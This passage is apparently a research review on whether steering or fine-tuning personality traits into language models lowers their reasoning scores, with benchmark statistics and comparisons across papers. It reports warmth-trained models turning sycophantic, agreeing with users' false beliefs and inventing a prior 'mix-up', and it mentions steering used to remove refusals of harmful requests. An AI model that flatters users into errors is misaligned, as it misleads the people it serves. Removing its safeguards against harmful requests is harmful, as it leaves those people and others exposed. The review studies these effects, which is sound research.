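Raj applied this to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, steering each in both directions on seven behaviours, which included sycophancy and refusal but none of the Big Five. The protected benchmarks were three multiple-choice tests, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. When the allowed drop on these benchmarks was one percentage point, the procedure chose no steering in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 settings (37.5%) both kept their effect and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a three-point limit, 40 of 55 settings did (72.7%), and with a five-point limit, 43 of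 56 did (76.8%). The average effect on behaviour was almost the same on the validation data (0.125) and the test data (0.124), so most failures came from the ability tests.

Although those three benchmarks were protected, GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points at the three-point settings, even with flexible scoring. Stronger steering tended to cause larger losses, which suggests that the fall was not just noise. Raj found that the real steering vectors affected behaviour far more than random, shuffled or KL-matched ones, but did not run these comparisons on GSM8K, so the fall in accuracy may have come from general damage.

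### Directions that fit only their own examples

The direction also needs to be tested on data that wasn't used to find it. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that separates cases where a model gives in to a user from cases where it keeps its correct answer. They began with 52 examples from 13 questions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose activations each have 1,536 numbers. With so few examples and so many numbers per activation, a difference of means can overfit, as Frising and Balcells's regressions could, and separate even arbitrary groups.

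They measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen "gives in" example scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen "holds firm" one. Chance is 0.5. The AUROC was 0.81 on the examples that had produced the direction, but only 0.53 when they left out each question in turn and tested the direction on it. They left out whole questions because several examples came from the same question and were nearly identical.

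In their full protocol, they added safeguards by repeating the analysis with shuffled labels, running it on a distinction they knew was present, and setting a pass mark of 0.70 in advance. With more data, the best results were 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in a small Llama model, both below the pass mark. The analysis scored 1.00 in both models on the known distinction, which was whether the user had pushed back at all.

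If a trait direction is overfitted to noise, steering along it may change neither the model's personality nor its mathematical performance. The unchanged performance would then wrongly suggest that personality and reasoning are separable. However, the protocol tests only whether a direction can detect a behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil did not steer with the directions that failed this test, and a direction that fails to detect a behaviour can still change it when used for steering.

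### How small a drop can a benchmark detect?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,400 questions and a true accuracy of 70%,

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,400) = 0.0122

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about ±2.4 points. If the steered and unsteered models answered separate sets of questions, the margin on the difference between their scores would be about ±3.4 points.

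When both answer the same questions, the researcher can do much better by comparing them question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Most questions come out the same both times and contribute no noise to the difference. What matters is the share f that flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the two kinds of flip nearly balance, the standard error is √(f/n). With 5% flipping,

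√(0.05 / 1,400) = 0.0060

and the margin is about ±1.2 points.

This helps explain Raj's results at the one-point budget. Each test had 1,172 to 1,500 questions, so if 5% of answers flipped, the confidence limit would lie about a point below the measured change. A harmless setting would then have a roughly even chance of failing each of the three benchmarks. Raj acknowledges that the low pass rate may partly reflect this uncertainty. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, so the margin would be about ±11 points if a fifth of the answers flipped. It is therefore unsurprising that only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear drop. Averaging over the settings reduces this uncertainty less than one might expect, because they all used the same 64 questions.

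Flips, which are answers that change between right and wrong, also show whether the model still solves the same problems. Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 GSM8K questions. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, yet 9.1% of the questions were answered correctly only by one version and 8.5% only by the other. In a large set of public results for compressed models, Singh found 145 comparisons with identical accuracy. In 128 of them, the models got different questions right. Some flips occur because a model picks its words partly at random, so a steering experiment should also compare two runs of the unsteered model.

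Averaging several answers to each question reduces this randomness. In an example with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that averaging cuts the error of a paired comparison from 4 points to 1 or 2. Published margins may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small, in which case a margin reported as ±1.2 points would actually be ±2 to ±3.

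### Showing that there was no drop

"No significant drop" means only that the data are compatible with no change. A test with 20 questions will often give that result, even for a badly damaged model. To support a claim of no drop, a researcher has to choose the largest drop that would not matter and show that the real drop is smaller.

The standard method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. One test can rule out a loss as large as the margin, and the other can rule out a gain that large. At the usual 5% level, both do so when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The table applies this to three invented experiments, each with 1,400 questions and a margin of ±2 points.

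| Answers lost | Answers gained | Change in points | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant drop? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | −0.7 | −1.9 to +0.5 | −1.7 to +0.3 | No | Yes |
| 200 | 190 | −0.7 | −3.5 to +2.1 | −3.0 to +1.6 | No | Not shown |
| 22 | 6 | −1.1 | −1.9 to −0.4 | −1.8 to −0.5 | Yes | Yes |

The first two experiments have the same net change, but only the first supports a claim of separability. In the third, the drop is real but within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean puzzles, reports this pattern in four models, with statistically detectable gaps of up to 4.8 points, well within a margin of 10. That margin would be far too wide to support the claim that a personality doesn't reduce reasoning ability.

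The researcher has to choose the equivalence margin before seeing the results. Any experiment passes if the margin comes from its own data, as it would if someone used the first experiment to declare the models equivalent within 1.7 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such figures as exclusion bounds, which rule out larger effects but don't establish equivalence. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance. Raj did set limits in advance, but only on losses. Separability also requires a limit on gains, since a trait that improved a model's mathematics would be entangled with that ability too.

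Small margins need long tests. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true change is zero, the number of questions is about

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × √f / m)²

where m is the margin. If 5% of answers flip, a two-point margin takes about 1,070 questions and a one-point margin about 4,300. Singh's own tables give lower numbers because they use 0.84 in place of 1.282, which allows for the test to fail at only one end of the margin. A half-point margin would take about 17,000 questions.

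## Does steering a model's personality lower its reasoning scores?

When Anthropic introduced persona vectors, it reported that steering with them could lower a model's MMLU score. The researchers had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that made the models evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, including a dataset of mathematics problems with mistaken solutions. They then subtracted the vector for the unwanted trait while the model generated its answers. This weakened the trait, but Anthropic says it also made the model "less intelligent", and that its other steering experiments had similar side effects.

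This shows that steering can reduce performance, but it is a weak test of whether personality and reasoning can be separated. Training had already changed the models before anyone steered them, MMLU measures knowledge more than reasoning, and none of the three traits is one of the Big Five. Hallucination is also partly a matter of getting facts wrong, so its vector may well include something that a knowledge test depends on.

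### Steering both ways along the Big Five

*Activation-Space Personality Steering*, the earlier of the two papers by Bhandari's group, tested both ends of every Big Five trait. Its method, hybrid layer selection, steers at two layers at once. One layer is fixed for each trait and gets 80% of the weight. The other gets 20% and is chosen for each prompt as the one where steering changes the model's output most. To choose the fixed layer, the researchers gave the model neutral prompts, added a tiny amount of the trait vector at each layer in turn, and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. They picked the layer with the highest combined score on three measures: the distance between the old and new probabilities, the KL divergence, and how often the most likely word changed.

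Using both layers made the steering stronger. On Llama-3-8B, the difference between steering toward and away from a trait averaged 2.64 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.47 for the fixed layer alone and 0.98 for the varying layer alone. However, the selection rule selects layers where the model's predictions are sensitive, whether or not the change in predictions relates to personality, so it could favour layers where steering also disturbs reasoning. Giving the varying layer more than 30% of the weight reduced both the steering effect and general ability.

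The steering coefficient was the largest value found that kept average fluency at 3.5 out of 5 or better. For the ability tests, it was 4 for Llama-3-8B and 6 for Ministral-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The tests were MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice school science questions. The table gives the unsteered scores in the first row and the changes in percentage points below.

| Steering | Llama, MMLU | Llama, ARC | Ministral, MMLU | Ministral, ARC | Gemma, MMLU | Gemma, ARC |
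|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score, %) | 69.3 | 84 | 72.0 | 83 | 67.6 | 80 |
| Toward openness | +0.5 | −2 | −1.8 | −4 | −2.6 | −3 |
| Away from openness | −2.2 | −6 | −0.9 | −3 | −0.1 | −5 |
| Toward conscientiousness | −0.8 | −4 | −4.1 | −5 | −0.7 | −2 |
| Away from conscientiousness | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | −3 | +1.1 | −1 |
| Toward extraversion | −1.8 | −6 | −1.9 | −2 | −1.4 | −2 |
| Away from extraversion | −0.9 | −2 | −0.9 | −3 | +0.4 | 0 |
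| Toward agreeableness | −0.9 | 0 | −4.5 | −8 | −1.1 | −3 |
| Away from agreeableness | +0.5 | 0 | +1.8 | +1 | +0.7 | +1 |
| Toward neuroticism | −1.8 | +2 | −0.9 | −9 | −2.1 | −6 |
| Away from neuroticism | 0.0 | −4 | −5.4 | −3 | −3.9 | −5 |

With steering, 23 of the 30 MMLU scores and 23 of the 30 ARC scores fell, with average changes of −1.3 and −2.9 points, although the researchers conclude that steering preserves the models' knowledge and reasoning. Most of these changes are too small to interpret individually. The MMLU scores for Llama and Ministral mostly differ by multiples of about 0.46 points, which suggests a test of 218 questions, while Gemma's differ by multiples of about 0.07, which suggests roughly 1,400. Every ARC score is a whole percentage, which is consistent with 100 questions, but the paper reports 500.

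If a tenth of the answers flipped between right and wrong, the margins of error would be about ±4.2 points for the shorter MMLU test, ±1.7 for the longer one and ±6.2 for ARC. Within these margins, Llama shows no clear change on either test. Most of the clear drops in the other two models came from steering toward agreeableness or toward higher or lower neuroticism. The general downward trend is also less convincing than it looks, because all ten changes in a column are measured against the same unsteered score. The models picked their words partly at random, so an unsteered run that scored high by chance would make all ten look like losses.

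Agreeableness is the only trait with a consistent pattern. In all three models, steering toward it lowered the MMLU score, and steering away from it raised the score. This could reflect a real link between agreeableness and MMLU performance rather than general damage from steering, but the gains were at most 1.8 points, and there was no control with random vectors to help test this.

Ministral's and Gemma's scores fell more when the researchers made the models more conscientious than when they made them less so. This does not fit the argument that a careless model should do worse because it checks its work less. Multiple-choice questions may offer little to check. But *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that reducing conscientiousness lowered scores on MMLU, which is also multiple-choice, so the type of test cannot be the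 whole explanation.

### The same trait at different costs

If a trait itself interfered with reasoning, giving a model that trait should lower its scores whatever the method. In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared three methods on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. For prompting, they showed the model examples of all five traits and asked it to adopt one. For fine-tuning, they trained a small set of added weights for each trait. For steering, they used differences of means from layers 5, 10, 15 and 20, with a strength calibrated for each layer. The table gives the change in how reliably the model showed the trait, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the change in MMLU accuracy, which appears to use the same scale.

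| Trait | Prompting, trait | Prompting, MMLU | Fine-tuning, trait | Fine-tuning, MMLU | Steering, trait | Steering, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +0.91 | −0.06 | +0.78 | 0.00 | +0.64 | −0.14 |
| Agreeableness | +0.50 | −0.07 | +0.97 | −0.13 | +0.44 | −0.45 |
| Neuroticism | +0.97 | −0.08 | +0.95 | −0.15 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| Openness | +0.24 | −0.07 | +0.21 | −0.09 | +0.10 | −0.03 |
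| Conscientiousness | +0.81 | −0.07 | +0.78 | +0.01 | +0.29 | −0.43 |

Fine-tuning made the model much more conscientious without lowering its MMLU score. Steering had less than half that effect on the trait but lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.43. A model can therefore become more conscientious without scoring lower, so the loss must have something to do with the steering vector or how the researchers applied it. We can learn little from the small loss for openness because steering barely changed that trait. Handa and colleagues thought the openness vector was contaminated with conscientiousness, but even a purified version raised openness by only 0.10.

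The two largest losses are so big that they probably reflect broken output. A fall of 0.45 takes any model that starts below 70% under 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options. Gemma-2-2B almost certainly started below 70%, since the much larger Llama-3-8B scored 69% in the tests above. Odd formatting is an unlikely cause, because Handa and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Mini to find the final answer in each response. But a model that rambles and never chooses an option would still score below the guessing rate, regardless of its ability.

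They also tested the models on GAIA, a benchmark of AI assistant tasks that often take several steps. Steering lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 0.13, while prompting raised it by 0.06 to 0.09. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, steering moved the bias score by as much as 29.7 points in one direction and 22.1 in the other. The steering results cover only Gemma-2-2B. For Llama-3-8B, prompting and fine-tuning changed MMLU accuracy by no more than 0.04.

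Handa and colleagues nonetheless describe steering as a middle ground between prompting and fine-tuning. Steering toward conscientiousness ranks first for stability among all their combinations of method and trait. The stability score is higher when results vary less across benchmarks and cases, so a high rank does not mean the model kept its accuracy.

### Small changes in reasoning, large changes in social behaviour

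*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a much broader test, found almost no harm to reasoning. The study steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five methods and measured the side effects on 18 datasets, including reasoning tests such as GPQA and ARC-Challenge. The steering aimed to stop the models from refusing harmful requests, to reduce hallucination and to reduce social bias, not to change personality.

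They summarised the unintended changes as

entanglement = √(mean of (steered score − original score)²)

Entanglement measures the typical size of changes in scores, ignoring their direction. If one score falls by 1 point and another rises by 2, entanglement is √((1 + 4)/2), or about 1.6 points. Averaged over methods and models, entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2% whichever behaviour the methods steered. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation, changed far more, worsening by 76% in the worst case.

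These averages include several interventions that barely changed the behavior they targeted, and such interventions will often have little effect on reasoning too. On refusal, for instance, two of the methods were highly effective in most of the models and the other three did almost nothing. Siu and colleagues also removed the strongest interventions before testing, discarding any combination of layer and coefficient that changed the model's next-word predictions on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, total entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination. The result is encouraging for developers who use such a filter, but it does not show that strong steering preserves reasoning.

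The two methods that worked best on refusal also differ from ordinary steering. They are based on removing a direction instead of adding a fixed amount of it. In its simplest form, for a vector v of length 1, the change is

h' = h − (h · v)v

Suppose v = (1, 0) and the model is answering a physics question with the activation (0.2, 3). Removing v gives (0, 3), a change of only 0.2, because the activation contained little of v. Adding 2v would give (2.2, 3), a change of 2. Removal therefore changes the activation only slightly on tasks where the direction is barely active, while addition changes it by the same amount on every task. This may partly explain why reasoning held up so well.

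### Where in the model the damage arises

Standard steering adds a vector to the residual stream. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suspected that strong steering makes text incoherent because this vector also carries differences unrelated to the trait, and a larger coefficient amplifies those too. If the trait enters the stream at a particular place, steering there should amplify fewer of the unrelated differences.

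They looked for that place in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). First they extracted persona vectors at the input and output of every attention and MLP step and compared the vectors' directions. In the residual stream, the direction changed sharply after layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, then changed little through the remaining layers.

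Each layer's attention consists of several heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs together. The researchers calculated how much each head in the critical layer contributed to the persona vector in the layer's total attention output. In each model, the same three heads contributed the most for all six personas, and the researchers named them Style Modulation Heads.

The researchers tested these heads by giving Qwen a prompt that called for a persona and setting the output of the heads, and of similar heads in two other layers, to zero. The persona faded quickly, while coherence and MMLU scores remained stable. Removing random heads did not weaken the persona. This is some of the best evidence for separability so far, because the model could lose much of its ability to express a persona without a measurable loss of knowledge. The test does not show that the model could still solve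 long problems, which MMLU hardly tests.

Steering only the three heads also preserved coherence better. The researchers varied the coefficient and calculated the average trait score each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. For the humorous persona in Qwen, this score was 17.8 when they steered the residual stream after the MLP, 29.6 after attention, and 60.7 when they steered the heads. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

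Much of the damage to coherence therefore seems to come from where researchers add the vector rather than from the persona itself. Izawa and colleagues attribute the damage to unrelated features in the residual stream, which is plausible, but they did not identify those features. Another possibility is that a head can write to only a small part of the stream, so steering a few heads limits how far the activation can move.

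When Izawa and colleagues amplified harmful personas such as evil, steering the heads sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than steering the residual stream did. They take this to mean that harmful behaviour is more than a style and depends partly on the mechanisms the model uses to handle facts and instructions.

Izawa and colleagues' results for ordinary residual-stream steering seem to contradict Anthropic's. They used the same two models and the layers Anthropic had recommended, but MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination. Scores stayed stable even at steering strengths that made the model's text incoherent. One difference is that Anthropic reported the MMLU loss in models it had first fine-tuned to have the trait. Another is that Izawa and colleagues steered only while the model wrote its response, which for MMLU may be just a letter,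 so the vector had little chance to lower the score.

The choice of layers also matters when steering emotions. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, steered Llama-3.1-8B toward emotions such as anger and joy. When they added vectors at every layer, about 70% of the model's open-ended answers expressed the intended emotion, but coherence was only 1.2 out of 5. When they added vectors built the same way only at layers 16 and 17, about 75% of answers expressed the emotion and coherence was 3.9, compared with 4.7 without steering.

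### Interpretive answers and matters of opinion

Written answers can reveal damage that a multiple-choice test misses. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) steered three models using seven traits, including humorous, optimistic, impolite and evil, by adding or subtracting twice the trait vector at a layer near the middle of each model. The models answered ten questions from school tests in science and English, writing ten answers per question under each condition. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 marked the answers against the official scoring guides, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 1.

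In Qwen3-4B, steering changed the reasoning score by an average of 0.172 across traits, and steering toward humour lowered it by 0.42. In gpt-oss-20b, steering toward evil lowered it by 0.443. The losses went beyond a change of tone, since the steered models invented evidence, contradicted themselves and left planning notes in their answers.

These losses look more like general damage than the effect of particular traits. Steering Qwen3-4B toward the opposite of each of the seven traits also lowered its scores. "Serious" and "factual" were among the most harmful directions, though a serious, factual character should not do badly on a school test. Wu and Henriksson also conclude that the vectors often acted as disturbances rather than controls on style, but they didn't run random vectors for comparison.

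Steering lowered marks more on English questions than on science questions. In Qwen3-4B, the average absolute change was 0.261 for English and 0.070 for science, a ratio of 3.7. The paper's headline figure, that interpretive tasks were up to 11 times more sensitive, comes from Qwen3-32B, where the changes were 0.105 and 0.010. The 3.7 is more reliable, because none of the 14 steering conditions had a statistically significant effect on Qwen3-32B's marks. Random variation in either direction adds to the average absolute change, so if English marks vary more from one answer to the next, some of the gap would appear without any steering.

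The models also received the scoring guide for each question. For a question about how substances cross a cell membrane, the guide may list most of the points that earn marks, so a steered model could still do well by repeating them. A literary question leaves more for the model to work out. The stable science marks are therefore weak evidence that scientific reasoning remained intact.

Wu and Henriksson found that steering a model's personality changed how strictly it marked answers. Models steered to be evil or impolite generally marked more harshly, while those steered to be good or optimistic marked more generously. The changes were no larger than 0.03 in the Qwen models but reached 0.233 in gpt-oss-20b. A model that marks more harshly may still understand answers as well as before, but its scores would no longer match those of the original model.

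Changing a model's character could also improve its accuracy. A sycophantic model agrees with users who are wrong, so a more sceptical one might make fewer errors. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steering Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with vectors for three roles inclined to doubt: a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. They added the vectors at layer 22 of 46 in Gemma and layer 32 of 64 in Qwen. For comparison, they built a vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

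The main test used philosophical questions in which the user first states an opinion, and measured how strongly the model preferred the option that agreed with the user. On average, the role vectors reduced this preference 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. In Gemma, ten random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. In Qwen, the random vectors also reduced agreement, and the reductions from the three role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger than the random average, so part of the effect there may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

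These philosophical questions have no agreed answers, so less agreement does not mean more accuracy. Kelkar and colleagues also gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones to check whether steering made it reject true statements. With the sceptic or judge vector, it stated the correct fact in all 16 cases, as it did without steering. With the devil's advocate vector, three cases were unclear.

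Even with 16 correct answers out of 16, the true error rate could be as high as about 17% at the 95% confidence level. For the eight cases in which the user was right, the limit is about 31%. The AI reviewer that marked the answers was also not blinded to which vector had produced them. According to the abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate* on the conference website, the role vectors kept the model accurate when the user was right, but the purpose-built vector did not. In the full paper, however, the model also scored 16 out of 16 with the purpose-built vector. Kelkar and colleagues also say there that the effect on general ability remains untested.

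### Strength, site, trait and task

The coefficients in these papers can't be used to tell which experiment steered hardest, because the vectors were scaled differently. Wu and Henriksson added twice the raw difference between two groups of responses. Kelkar and colleagues scaled their vectors to length 1 and multiplied them by 2,000 in Gemma and 200 in Qwen, whose activations are smaller. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* also used vectors of length 1, with a coefficient of 4 and a separate overall gain.

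Within a single set-up, stronger steering usually degrades the model's output more. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues raised the coefficient from 3 to 5 at layers 16 and 17, the share of answers with the intended emotion rose from 50% to about 75%, while coherence fell from 4.6 to 3.9. Studies therefore disagree partly because they chose the steering strength differently. Siu and colleagues rejected settings that changed ordinary predictions too much, while Wu and Henriksson used the same coefficient for every trait and model, although a coefficient that is mild in one model can be destructive in another.

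Where steering is applied also matters, but the results from attention heads and from layers 16 and 17 concern coherence, so we can't assume that the same fix would restore lost reasoning. To test this, a researcher would have to steer a trait through the heads and through the residual stream, match the two by trait strength, and compare scores on problems that require long derivations. A loss that appeared only with residual-stream steering would have come from the intervention, while a loss that appeared with both would more likely come from the trait itself.

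A trait may also help with some tasks and hinder others. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) steered Big Five traits using features from sparse autoencoders and tested the models' social abilities. Extraversion improved teamwork and expression but made the models worse at managing details. Neuroticism weakened goal-setting and rule-following but slightly improved creativity. The tests did not measure reasoning, but they show how an average score could hide a gain in one skill and a loss in another.

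The choice of task is probably the biggest reason the reported losses differ. The smallest losses come mainly from multiple-choice tests. Raj's steering settings, which aimed to limit the loss on such tests to three points, lowered accuracy on GSM8K's written mathematics problems by about ten points. None of the Big Five experiments covered here included a similar mathematics test, so their small losses on MMLU and ARC-Challenge may underestimate the effect on extended reasoning.

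## Does training a character into a model lower its reasoning?

Steering alters a model's activations while it works through a problem, which can itself do damage. Fine-tuning doesn't interfere in this way, so if a fine-tuned model scores lower than before, the cause is the change training made to its weights. But a trait is harder to isolate in training. Researchers can reverse or shrink a steering vector, or compare it with a random one, whereas a training set contains thousands of conversations and the model learns from everything in them. If the friendly examples are also shorter, mostly about cooking, or sometimes wrong, the model may learn that along with the friendliness.

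Most of the experiments below limit the change with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The original table of weights W stays fixed, and training adjusts two thin tables, B and A, whose product the model adds to W:

W' = W + s · BA

where s is a fixed multiplier. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 8 columns, training adjusts 65,536 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. That leaves less room for overwriting what the model knows, though a small change to the weights can still alter behaviour a great deal.

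### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to be warm: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They define warmth as how far a model's text leads people to infer good intentions, friendliness and sociability, which is close to the Big Five trait of agreeableness.

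For the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, researchers took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT exchanges that users chose to share. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 responses to sound warmer. In instructions printed in the preprint, they told it to write in the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend" but keep every fact unchanged. They checked 50 of the rewritten responses by hand.

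The models then answered questions in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The test used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if about a relative), and 125 from Disinfo, which tests whether a model promotes conspiracy theories and other falsehoods. The original models had error rates of 4 to 35%. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract reports larger increases of 10 to 30 points, which presumably include results from the harder conditions the team also tested.

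In those conditions, the user's message included something personal. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

### Failing to reason and declining to contradict

In one of the team's examples, a user is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees. The warm training may have left the model's knowledge and reasoning ability intact, and only made it less likely to tell a sad person that they are wrong.

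Ibrahim and colleagues asked warm models and the original models the same questions with and without a wrong belief attached, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user stated no belief, and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong one. So about 4 of the 11 points appear only when a correct answer would contradict the user.

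That leaves 7 points that open disagreement can't explain. Some of the plain questions invite agreement. When asked whether vegetarian foods in shops commonly contain hidden meat, for example, the warm Llama-70B replied that many sometimes do. But most trivia questions only require a name. In the preprint, the warm Mistral-Small was asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. It apologised for "the mix-up earlier", told the user they were right, and named John Swinney. There had been no earlier mix-up, and the man who resigned was Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded. The model seems to have learned a routine for responding to a user's correction and applied it to a first question.

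The warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K and MMLU, the tests closest to reasoning, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. If a model can still use a piece of knowledge to answer an MMLU question, it hasn't lost that knowledge, even if it reports it less reliably in a chat. This supports the view that warmth training changed what the models said more than what they could work out. The evidence is incomplete because the team ran GSM8K and MMLU without emotional messages or wrong beliefs, and with less randomness in word choice.

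### Warmth or the training data?

Ibrahim and colleagues checked in several ways whether warmth itself lowered accuracy. The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. Controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Asking for warmth in a system prompt, without extra training, also tended to lower accuracy, though the drop was smaller and less consistent.

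As the most important check, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and condition, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of conditions. This suggests that the warm models' higher error rates came from the warm tone rather than from fine-tuning on these conversations in general. The comparison is less clean for GPT-4o because the team had to train its cold version at a lower learning rate, which changes the weights in smaller steps.

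A cold style is not a neutral one, however. Directness might improve accuracy and hide some of the harm done by the conversations. To find out, one would have to train on the original responses with no change of tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, did this with three models of about 8 billion weights. They used 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, nearly ten times as many as the earlier team, and made three versions: the original responses, uniformly warm ones, and "adaptive" ones whose tone suited the subject. This design splits the effect of warmth training in two:

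warm − untrained = (no tone − untrained) + (warm − no tone)

The table shows the change from the untrained model in percentage points. The first bracket shows the effect of the conversations, and the second shows the effect of rewriting them warmly. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model lost 23 points after training on the warm conversations and 27 after training on the originals, so the warm rewriting accounts for a gain of 4.

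| Benchmark | Llama, no tone | Llama, warm | Qwen3, no tone | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek, no tone | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0 | −3 | −6 | −5 | −8 | −1 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

The warm version did better than the no-tone version in eight of these 15 comparisons, worse in six and the same in one. So for small models trained on this much ShareGPT data, most of the loss comes from the data. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to distribution shift, because ShareGPT consists of long, rambling chats while the benchmarks consist of single, precise questions. That fits the earlier finding that Llama-8B, the smallest model, was the only one whose MMLU score fell.

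The result from Shi and colleagues does not refute the earlier one from Ibrahim and colleagues. Shi and colleagues ran TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice tests, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues counted errors in free text. TriviaQA is the closest match between the studies, and there warm training did 4 points worse than no-tone training in two of the three models, although the test required an exact match and may have penalised chattier answers. The sycophancy test left almost no room for scores to worsen, because the untrained models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time. The no-tone control covers only small models and the cold control covers only Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o, so both teams could be right about the models they tested.

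Some of the new evidence points the other way. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a series of increasingly warm prompts, and its GSM8K accuracy fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6%. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so distribution shift in training can't explain the drop. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy instead rose from 39.0% to 64.6% with a warm prompt. A jump that large suggests the plain-prompt score understated the model's ability, which makes the Llama figures in the table's first row hard to trust.

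Warmth training also reduced honesty more than mathematical ability. In a second experiment, the team trained the models on 4,803 examples closer to the benchmarks, with either a uniformly warm or an adaptive tone. The warm versions lost at most 4 points on GSM8K, but they lost 23, 9 and 13 points on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise believes. The adaptive versions scored higher than the warm ones on MASK in all three models, as they had with the ShareGPT data. MASK has only 125 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but the agreement across all six comparisons is stronger evidence. The mathematics result is also uncertain, because the examples came from the training portions of datasets like those in the tests, and practice on similar problems may have offset some harm.

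Shi and colleagues also put test questions inside emotional messages. On GSM8K, the warm-trained Llama and DeepSeek models each lost 2 points, so warmth training did not make their math scores drop sharply when a user was upset. The emotional messages affected medical reasoning more. The untrained Llama fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering the question.

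How the training examples combine tone and substance may therefore matter more than the tone. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) apply this approach to a related problem. Warmth training can make models easier to talk into harmful answers, so they rewrite the user's side of the training conversations to be disagreeable and pair it with warm, calming responses. This gives the model examples of staying warm without giving in.

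### Characters written as constitutions

Warmth training has a model imitate rewritten text, whereas companies that do character training usually start with a description of who the assistant should be. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version of that process in *Open Character Training*. The sarcastic and poetic models that declined to help a user buy steroids came from this work.

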